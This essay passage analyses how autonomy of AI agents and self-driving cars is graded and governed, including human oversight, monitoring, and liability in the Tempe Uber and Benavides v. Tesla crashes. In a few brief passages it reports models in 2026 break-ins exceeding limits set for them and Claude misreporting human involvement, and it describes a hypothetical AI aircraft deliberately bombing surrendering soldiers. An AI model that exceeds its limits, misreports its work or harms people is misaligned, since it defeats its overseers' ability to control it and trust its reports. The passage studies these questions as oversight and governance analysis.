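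*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) offers another method, which scores autonomy by inspecting code, and tests it on AutoGen, a software framework for building agents. The inspection covers what actions the code permits, what the agent can reach, how agents interact with each other, whether they consult the user and whether the system keeps logs. An agent that can run any code, has internet access and never consults anyone gets a high score, even if it does poor work. Feng and colleagues object that code inspection misses how users and agents actually interact. It is best combined with a trial, which shows what the agent does with the freedom its code allows.

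### The case for grading the agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, come closer to the property view. They treat autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction or control. They grade it from A.0 (none) to A.5 (full), on a scale adapted from the levels of driving automation. They also grade an agent's efficacy (its power to affect its environment), the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks. Together, the four grades form an "agentic profile".

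| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same grade for autonomy, but AlphaGo can affect only a game. This is a good reason not to regulate by level of autonomy alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still want oversight to become stricter as autonomy increases. An agent at A.1 may need only periodic review, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. They argue that without such grades, regulators might hold very different agents to the same standard, which would burden some needlessly and leave others with too little oversight.

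Their account treats autonomy as only partly a property of the system. The grade descriptions mention the "principal", the person or group directing the agent, who at A.2 must be ready to take over at any time. They also say that new tools or a new deployment can change a system's profile even if the underlying model stays the same. But unlike Feng and colleagues, they expect some improvements in ability to raise autonomy directly. An agent with better reasoning may get past obstacles that would have forced a weaker one to ask for help. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) likewise defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, and lists it among five dimensions that researchers can evaluate.

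An earlier framework by Morris and colleagues, first published in 2023, ranked AI systems by their performance and the breadth of their abilities, and it also covered autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest that it associates powerful capabilities with the higher levels of autonomy. But Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes it in a footnote to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as treating autonomy as a separate choice about deployment. Both readings can be right if a system's capability sets its maximum level of autonomy and people choose a level at or below that.

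Developers' safety frameworks test mainly for what a model can do. As Feng and colleagues describe them, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treat the ability to complete certain long tasks autonomously, such as AI research, as a threshold for greater risk. Feng and colleagues think a pass-or-fail test is too crude. An agent that earns money entirely by itself would pass such a test, while one that needs a single click of approval, which a user could give in a second, would fail even though the risks are similar.

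This is a fair criticism of the test, but it is also a reason not to rely on the design view. If one click removes the difference, most of the risk comes from what the agent can do, and the setting adds little protection. A developer that sells a model to thousands of customers cannot know which settings they will choose, so it has good reason to test the model's abilities before release.

### Separate scores for capability and permission

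Since both sides have a point, an obvious solution is to score an agent's capability and permission separately. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this for the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. They compare an AI agent to an employee who could easily do a task alone but still has to ask a manager first.

Their capability score runs from C1, for a model or tool that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, for an agent that could run an entire operation. The permission score runs from A1 to A5, with a nickname for the human role at each level: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it can act, but people supervise it and can generally reverse its actions. At A4 people set goals and limits in advance and no longer approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

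Reviewers first score the agent's capability, which limits the permission level it can get. A C3 agent, for example, can have A3 at most. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, based on how much harm the agent could do and whether anyone could undo it. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower permission level. If it is too high even at A1, the team must redesign the application.

The company uses the framework for two systems and has set both one level below the maximum. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It scores C4 because it can break down a request such as "find and fix data gaps" into steps and assign them to specialised agents. The company allows it only A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on the repaired data. The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It scores C3 but may only advise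 (A2), because mistakes could endanger people and the wrong equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates or accident figures for either system, so the examples show that a company can use the two scores, but not that doing so prevents harm.

The capability score is also less "inherent" than Zheng and colleagues suggest, because they score the whole system, including the software that coordinates its agents. In the drilling-data system, engineers limited each agent's reasoning to about three or four steps because language models are less reliable over longer chains. Zheng and colleagues cite this limit as one reason the system falls short of C5. The engineers therefore chose part of what is measured as capability. This supports the strongest form of the design view, in which abilities are design choices too.

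Zheng and colleagues argue that a company should not give an agent more autonomy than it is prepared to be accountable for, and that at A5 the organisation that delegated the authority remains accountable. An internal policy does not bind a court, but it could be useful evidence in a negligence case. A company that had rated an agent too risky to act alone, and then let it do so, would struggle to argue that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

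Safin and Balta add that people should consider an agent's tools when setting its autonomy. As an agent becomes more autonomous, people have fewer chances to correct its errors, so it should have less power to do damage. In one of their examples, an agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings for staff. It can run almost unattended because it cannot change any official record. An agent that submits contracts or makes payments needs more supervision, even if it uses the same model.

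### The objection to levels

Some critics reject the idea of levels altogether. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) reviews eleven legal, policy and industry frameworks and concludes that regulators commit a "levels of autonomy" fallacy. It argues that a chatbot and an agent differ structurally, but frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and NIST's refer to "varying levels of autonomy", as if the two differed only in how closely people watch them.

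A chatbot produces text and stops. To make an agent, a developer puts the same kind of model inside a loop:

1. A program prompts the model, which produces text.
2. The program reads part of that text as a command, such as a database query.
3. It runs the command on another system.
4. It adds the result to the model's input and starts again, until some condition ends the loop.

On this account, an agent is autonomous because no human has to confirm a command between the second step and the third. A small, old model in such a loop is highly agentic if it has permission to change a database, while a state-of-the-art model that only writes text has no agency. Osmond and Jego also reject definitions of agentic AI that require several agents, since one model in a loop is enough. They criticized two European bodies on this point, but the criticism applies equally to the OECD's usage.

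Their argument strongly supports the design view. Somebody writes the loop, connects the tools and grants the permissions, and Osmond and Jego want regulators to audit these decisions. The argument is weaker as an objection to levels of autonomy. A loop may be present or absent, but systems with a loop can still differ in autonomy. A developer can require confirmation for every command, for payments only or for none, and can let the loop run for a minute or a week. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on how to halt AI agents, says that autonomy "admits of degrees". At the low end, a tool that can contain a loop proposes actions for a person to approve, and at the high end, a system runs continuously unless someone overrides it.

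Osmond and Jego also overstate how much control a developer has. They describe an agent's behaviour as strictly bounded by its tool permissions, its surrounding software and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Permissions can be real barriers, but a prompt is only text that the model may fail to follow. They make this point themselves against a proposal for agents that check their own actions against treaties, dismissing it as "merely advanced prompt engineering". Some of the models in the 2026 break-ins exceeded limits people had set for them, which is hard to explain from settings alone.

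Elsewhere they say that an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable to the original developer. That would not help a developer much against a negligence claim, because foreseeability in negligence concerns the kind of harm, not the exact steps that led to it.

### What users allow in practice

The autonomy agents use in practice can differ from the autonomy their developers allow. For its usage study, published in February 2026, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, its coding agent, where it could follow whole sessions. Others came from customers who build their own products on Claude, where it could examine only individual tool calls, such as a search or an edit to a file.

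Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. The rise didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that capability was not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it harder tasks, and the product also improved. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because people might take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out a jump. The number of users was also growing quickly.

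Users' habits are better evidence that people affect an agent's level of autonomy. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn this off. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, although they may also have had harder tasks that needed more human input.

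The model also affected the level of autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic notes that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", but does not estimate how much each contributes. Its definition of autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, rather than a fixed property of a model, is close to the relational view. However, one company can be responsible for more than one of the three contributors, as Anthropic is for both the model and the product in Claude Code. Anthropic writes in *Trustworthy agents* that it trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, so Claude's tendency to ask questions is both a property of the model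 and a design choice by its developer.

Among the customers' tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Those shares are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The data also covers only one developer's models, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results fairly easily.

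Anthropic concludes from the study that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes. It would prefer rules that ensure people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence gives the conclusion some support. Anthropic reports in *Trustworthy agents* that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval, and a person who clicks "yes" without reading provides little oversight.

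### Limits on the highest levels

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. According to Safin and Balta, the main reason Mitchell and colleagues give is that the risk to people rises steadily with autonomy, so partly autonomous agents under meaningful human oversight offer a better balance of risk and benefit. The recommendation assumes, at least in part, that autonomy is a design choice, because it would make little sense if agents became fully autonomous by themselves once models were capable enough.

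The claim that risk rises with autonomy is more plausible when the task and tools stay the same. An agent that moved reactive chemicals in a laboratory without supervision would presumably be more dangerous than one that waited for a chemist's approval. Across different tasks, greater autonomy may come with less risk. In Anthropic's data, Claude rated groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Automated checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

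Even so, more supervision does not always make an agent safer. Feng and colleagues point out that users may introduce errors if the material is too complex for them to understand. They think a Level 5 agent could be justified in such a case, or in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world, though the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter and consider full autonomy undesirable unless developers have contained the agent's effects, aligned it robustly and significantly limited its capabilities. The disagreement is partly about terms, because Feng's Level 5 still includes an emergency off-switch, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.5 has no oversight or control.

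Singapore's guidance for companies treats autonomy as a design choice. In January 2026 its government launched a framework for AI agents, which it described as the first of its kind. According to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), organisations should assess risks in advance, limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define significant checkpoints that require human approval. They should also test their agents, restrict them to approved services and train users. The framework itself, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, was developed by the agency IMDA and has a section on how to "bound risks through design". According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, this includes a system of identities and permissions for agents.

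In March 2026, two months after the launch, Osmond and Jego criticised Singapore's older 2020 framework for describing some AI systems as having "full control". Their review does not cover the new guidance, which is much closer to what they want because it focuses on tools, permissions and points of approval. The new guidance also avoids constant approval requests by reserving checkpoints for significant actions. The ministry's examples of risky actions include making a payment and updating a customer database. A company that followed the guidance would probably have kept a checkpoint on the maintenance agent's access to the live database, while letting it repair other faults overnight.

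The ministry treats autonomy as a property of agents as well as a setting. It warns that their "increased capability and autonomy" make it harder to hold people accountable, partly because people come to trust a system that has worked well before. Its guidance is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and it insists that humans remain ultimately accountable. A company that buys an agent can choose its tools and checkpoints, but the developer trained the model and so had far more influence over what the agent does between checkpoints.

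## Self-driving cars and the maker's stated level of automation

Carmakers had to divide work between people and machines before developers of AI agents did. Regulators, researchers and manufacturers often describe the division with a standard called J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards, first issued it in January 2014. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels of automation, and the manufacturer decides which one applies.

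### The six levels

SAE International divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens. Choosing a destination is not part of this work. A system's level of automation depends on which parts it performs, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether it works only in certain conditions. Those conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, make up its operational design domain.

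| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something fails | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to drive | Limited |
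| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Any that a typical driver could manage |

The biggest change for the person in the driver's seat is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer, accelerate and brake for an hour without help, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the person can stop watching but must respond when the car signals them to take over. At Level 4 the person is a passenger and may sleep.

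A higher level does not always mean a more capable machine. As SAE International notes, shuttles that follow a fixed, enclosed course at an airport have operated at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far better technology. Describing a feature accurately therefore usually requires both its level and its operating conditions, which fits the relational view of autonomy. The manufacturer sets these conditions as well as the level, sometimes for business reasons such as revenue or risk.

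SAE International avoids the word "autonomous". Researchers once used it for systems with the "ability and authority" to make decisions independently, a pairing close to Bradshaw and colleagues' self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Over time, people began to use the word for anything automated. Lawyers use "autonomy" to mean self-government, and SAE International argues that even the most advanced driving system does not govern itself, because it runs on algorithms and obeys its users. In other words, such a car may have much operational autonomy but no moral autonomy.

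### Why nobody can measure a car's level

One heading in the standard is "Levels are Assigned, Rather than Measured, and Reflect the Design Intent". SAE International's reason is that no set of tests could conclusively identify a feature's level, because the level expresses what the manufacturer intends the person and the system each to do. For example, a test drive can show that a car stayed in its lane for an hour, but not whether the person in the seat was supposed to be watching, which depends on the design and on the instructions to the user.

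Poor performance does not automatically change a feature's level of automation. If a manufacturer designs a feature for Level 5 and the car meets a road it can't handle, the feature is still Level 5. If the user of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the user is still required to be ready to drive.

This is an unusually pure form of the design view. J3016 does not require an independent body to test the developer's claim, as Feng and colleagues' proposed five levels for AI agents would. US policy added a light check in 2016. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, manufacturers were to determine their vehicles' levels themselves, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would review them and advise any manufacturer it disagreed with.

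Manufacturers can't honestly choose any level they like, though. SAE International expects them to draw on what they know from design, development and testing when they assign a level. In SAE's example, a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to take over after a failure is at Level 3, even if its maker would prefer to advertise Level 4.

The standard does less to stop a manufacturer from stating a lower level than its system could support. Each level sets minimum capabilities, so a firm can sell a very capable system as Level 2 and leave the driver to supervise it. The level would be the same whether the firm was being cautious, as NASA was with its early Mars rovers, or wanted the driver to take the blame for crashes. SAE International describes its levels as "technical rather than legal" and adds that they imply no judgement about performance, so "Level 2" does not establish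 in court that the driver alone was at fault.

### When drivers stop watching

According to SAE International, a driver who neglects the road while using driver assistance still has the role of driver. Such neglect increases the danger without changing the system's level of automation. Research cited in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) helps explain why it is common. The research found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they do worse when failures are rare. A manufacturer that improves a Level 2 system may therefore make its drivers less attentive, even though the system still depends on their attention.

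The NTSB calls this automation complacency. It cited driver inattention and overreliance on Level 2 automation as part of the probable cause of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to detect inattentive drivers and alert them.

Product names may add to the problem. In 2019 the NTSB wrote that names such as Autopilot (Tesla), ProPilot (Nissan) and Pilot Assist (Volvo) could confuse the public about how much the cars could do. No production car in the United States was self-driving, but many people were using that term for cars on sale.

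Drivers who rely too much on the system can face prosecution. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes this as probably the first felony case against a motorist using partial automation.

Manufacturers can face consequences as well. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla recalled 2.3 million cars in 2023 because Autopilot did not do enough to alert inattentive drivers. Lawsuits over how Tesla describes its cars have had mixed results. According to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*, a federal appeals court dismantled one class action by customers who accused the company of misleading them about self-driving capabilities.

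The label "driver assistance" is therefore only a partial defence for a manufacturer. It establishes that the driver had a duty to watch, but liability also depends on foreseeability. Each time investigators find that drivers relied too heavily on a system, it becomes harder for the manufacturer to argue that it could not have foreseen the next case.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

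The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds:

- The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
- When it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking could handle. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an unavoidable crash, and relied on the safety driver instead.
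- Vasquez, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. It concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system.

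The NTSB also criticised many of Uber's decisions. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. About five months before the crash, it had begun testing with one employee in each car instead of two. It had cameras facing its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

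Prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez differently. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked Sheila Polk, the attorney for Yavapai County, to decide on charges. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why. She returned the case to the local office for further review, and Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020.

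In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reports that her lawyer wanted Uber to share the blame, arguing that the company had made a crash "not a question of if but when" by sending her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road.

Houck calls the car Level 3 in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, while the NTSB concluded that it was intended to be Level 4. The NTSB's reading fits J3016 better, because SAE International specifically warns against downgrading a test vehicle to Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it.

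But a person in a finished Level 4 car has no duty to watch the road, whereas Vasquez did. Her task that night was much like a Level 2 driver's, and her duties came from the job Uber had given her. "Level 4" described the product Uber hoped to build, so anyone relying on the level alone would have wrongly concluded that she did not need to watch the road.

Uber also settled quickly with Herzberg's family, as Houck notes, so no jury divided the fault between the company and its employee. A jury would not have seen the NTSB's report, because federal law bars its use as evidence in civil claims for damages.

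### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided the fault after a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

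McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who then took Tesla to trial. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. That weakened one of Tesla's usual arguments, that it warns owners in its manuals to be ready to intervene at all times. A pedestrian has never agreed to those terms and has probably never read them.

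The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three technologies, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists:

- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road
- a camera to check that he was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

They also argued, as Fortune reported, that Autopilot detected the SUV and failed to warn McGee.

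J3016 gives Tesla some support on geofencing. According to SAE International, manufacturers design Level 3 and Level 4 features to prevent their use outside the intended conditions, unlike features at Levels 1 and 2. Autopilot was a Level 2 feature, so Tesla could point out that Level 2 did not call for geofencing. But SAE International describes what features at each level do, without claiming that fitting the description makes a feature safe. Before the trial, the court ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could activate it on roads it was not designed for.

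In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) calls the result a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory of defect.

The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share came to about $42.6 million. CBT News reports that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

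Tesla bore a third of the responsibility but owed almost twice the victims' total losses because the jury added punitive damages. Its 33% share of responsibility reduced only the compensation. For the punitive award, jurors had to consider Tesla's conduct, including its knowledge of the danger and the degree of its misconduct. Their instructions, which the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) summarises, defined gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it showed conscious disregard for people's lives, safety or rights. Jurors also had to consider Tesla's finances. The company was worth about $1 trillion at the time, so the $200 million punitive award was roughly 0.02% of its value.

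Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune. It asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August 2026.

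The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups support Tesla in the appeal. They argue that McGee was steering and accelerating himself, that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that the missing technologies were not customary at the time. The last point matters because Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the manufacturer made the product. They add that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car brake for things that aren't there and cause other collisions. That concern is reasonable, but it applies to only one of the three technologies and not to geofencing.

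The groups also claim, less convincingly, that it was well known in 2019 that drivers had to supervise Autopilot. That same year, the NTSB reported confusion about what such systems could do. Drivers may also know the rule and not follow it, as the research on complacency suggests. The Florida test, which the groups quote, requires a product to perform as safely as consumers expect when used as intended "or in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Distraction was foreseeable by 2019, although McGee's combination of distraction and acceleration may have been harder to predict.

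The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment. If it doesn't, they ask it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek. If the compensation stayed at $42.6 million, the limit would be about $128 million and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total.

| | Tempe, 2018 | Key Largo, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | Intended as Level 4, but still under test | Level 2 |
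| Duty of the person in the seat | Watch the road and intervene | Watch the road and intervene |
| What that person was doing | Looking towards a phone | Reaching for a phone |
| Main criticism of the company | Removed the second employee and switched off Volvo's safety systems | Let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep them attentive |
| Result for the person | Conviction for endangerment | Settlement, and 67% of the responsibility |
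| Result for the company | No criminal charge, and a settlement | 33% of the responsibility and about $243 million in damages, under appeal |

These cases do not show that courts are more lenient toward companies whose cars have higher levels of automation, because the people in the two cars had the same duty and the companies faced different legal proceedings. Uber may have failed to take reasonable care even though a prosecutor decided not to charge it, and the civil verdict against Tesla does not establish that the company committed a crime.

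### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In the American cases, lawyers argued about responsibility after someone had died. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires a responsible company to be identified before a self-driving car goes on the road.

A vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it was designed or adapted with the intention that it could travel autonomously, and it can do so safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

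Like J3016, the first part of the test depends on what the maker intended. The second requires the vehicle to perform as intended, so an unsafe car would fail however confident its manufacturer was. Ministers must also set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They can limit a vehicle's authorisation to particular places and circumstances. The Act therefore combines the design view, the property view and some of the relational view in one approval process.

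Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. This company is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. If the vehicle drives badly, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company can also be prosecuted for withholding safety information or giving false information. But it does not become the "driver" under criminal law, so it would not be convicted of speeding each time a car broke the limit.

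Some authorised cars will still need a person who can take the controls, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, this person cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, including for speeding or dangerous driving. This immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The user-in-charge still has some ordinary duties, such as having insurance. A licensed operator must oversee the journeys of vehicles with no user-in-charge.

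Injured people have a separate route to compensation under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove a defect in the software.

The 2024 Act would not have given McGee immunity. Autopilot required him to monitor the road, so his car could not have travelled "autonomously" in the Act's sense. Vasquez would not have had immunity either, since Uber employed her to supervise an unfinished system. The Act does address the confusion the NTSB described. Ministers can reserve certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles, and companies may not promote other vehicles in ways likely to mislead people about whether those vehicles can drive themselves.

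Most of these rules depend on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026, and implement the Act fully, including the system of authorisation and immunity, in the second half of 2027.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Jurors and legislators have their own intuitions about blame, and psychologists have studied how automation affects such intuitions. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

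In some of the stories only one driver made a mistake, such as when the secondary driver steered a car on a safe course into the pedestrian. Participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. In others, the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

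Tempe was a case of this second kind. The system failed to recognise Herzberg, and Vasquez failed to intervene. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would under-react to faulty automation in such cases. They suggested that national safety rules might work better than leaving juries to set the standard.

In *Attributing Blame to Robots*, which first appeared online in 2019, Furlough, Stokes and Gillan tested whether describing a robot as autonomous affects how much people blame it. Participants read stories in which a human and a robot working together failed at a task, then divided the blame between the human, the robot and the circumstances. Overall, humans received the most blame. Robots described as autonomous received almost as much as the humans, while those described as non-autonomous received almost as little as the circumstances.

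This suggests that calling a machine autonomous can lead people to blame it more, but it doesn't show that the word misleads them. A reader who learns that a robot is autonomous may reasonably infer that the human had less control over it and so deserves less blame. The effect would be a problem if a company used the word for a system that a person was supposed to supervise, or if people mistook operational autonomy for moral autonomy.

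Participants in this experiment could blame the robot but had no separate option for the company that made it, so some of those who blamed the robot may have been thinking of its designers. A court has to resolve that ambiguity because a claimant has to sue a person or a company.

Survey answers also differ from verdicts because participants usually read a short scenario and follow their own sense of fairness. The jurors in *Benavides* heard from both sides, received legal instructions and deliberated for about seven hours. They still assigned 67% of the responsibility to the human driver and 33% to Tesla, in line with what the results of Awad and colleagues suggested. But Tesla's share was enough to make it liable, and the punitive damages did not depend on the size of that share. A survey that recorded only the split would have understated the consequences for Tesla.

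## Autonomous weapons and the argument that nobody is responsible

After the crashes in Tempe and Key Largo, lawyers disagreed about how to divide responsibility between drivers and companies. Some philosophers argue that if a machine is sufficiently autonomous, there may be no person who meets the conditions for blame. Their main example of this "responsibility gap" is a weapon that chooses its own targets.

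### Machines that keep learning

The term "responsibility gap" dates from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which examined how people usually assign responsibility for machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. In both cases, responsibility lies with whoever had control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.

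This arrangement breaks down if a machine learns while in use. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films each stretch of ground, records how hard it was to cross, and plans its route from these records. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator did not steer it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the rover relied on data it had collected on Mars. In another example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting.

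Matthias traces the loss of control to changes in programming. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every line. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its trainer has to infer the content from tests. A system that uses reinforcement learning improves by trial and error, so mistakes are a necessary part of how it works. Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic and wanted moral practice and legislation to address the gap in responsibility.

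These examples show that nobody could predict the machine's specific behaviour, but that doesn't mean nobody is responsible. The manufacturer could have known that an elevator learning by trial and error would sometimes leave people waiting, even though it could not have known that this one would strand that executive on that day. That would make the harm foreseeable in a negligence case. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. The article mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but its argument is much stronger about blame than about compensation, because strict liability doesn't require control over the particular event.

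### The surrendering soldiers

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The bombing is deliberate, with no targeting error or confusion in the aircraft's orders. The AI has reasons for it, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

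Combined with the 2004 account of control, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is unethical to use a kind of weapon if typically nobody can justly be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it.
3. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes its own choices, which its programmers and commander do not control.
4. Neither the programmers nor the commander are therefore justly responsible for those choices.
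5. The weapon is not responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
6. There are no other candidates, so nobody is justly responsible for the resulting deaths.
7. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons.

Premise 3 treats autonomy as a property of the machine. In Sparrow's account, a system's autonomy breaks the connection between the programmers and the results. On the design view, the programmers gave the weapon its independence and the commander decided to use it, so that independence seems to be something they should answer for rather than an excuse.

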